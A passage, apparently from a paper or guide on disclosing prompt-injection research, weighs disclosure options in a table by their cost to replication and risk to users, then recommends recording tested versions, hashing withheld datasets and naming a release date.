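| Hold everything until a fix or deadline | Others wait, and the tested version may disappear | No warning in the meantime |
| Publish everything early | None | Attackers may act before they do |
| Share injections openly | None | More copied attacks until detectors catch up |
| Let the vendor decide | Outsiders may never be able to check | They may never learn of the risk |
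| Leave out product names | Nobody can repeat the test on the same product | They can't tell whether they are affected |
| Delay the data | Checking waits, perhaps past the next update | Small, if the paper says which setting to change |
| Restrict access to vetted people | Independent researchers may be shut out | Most can't use the defense |
| Publish the defense first | Others can't yet measure how well it works | Small, unless the defense reveals the attack |

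Researchers who withhold data can limit the harm to replication by recording exactly which versions they tested and when, and by publishing a hash of the dataset. Once the data are released, anyone can use the hash to check that the files are unchanged. Researchers should also name a release date. Szczepaniak and colleagues made theirs depend on notifying every vendor, so one missing notice could delay the release indefinitely.
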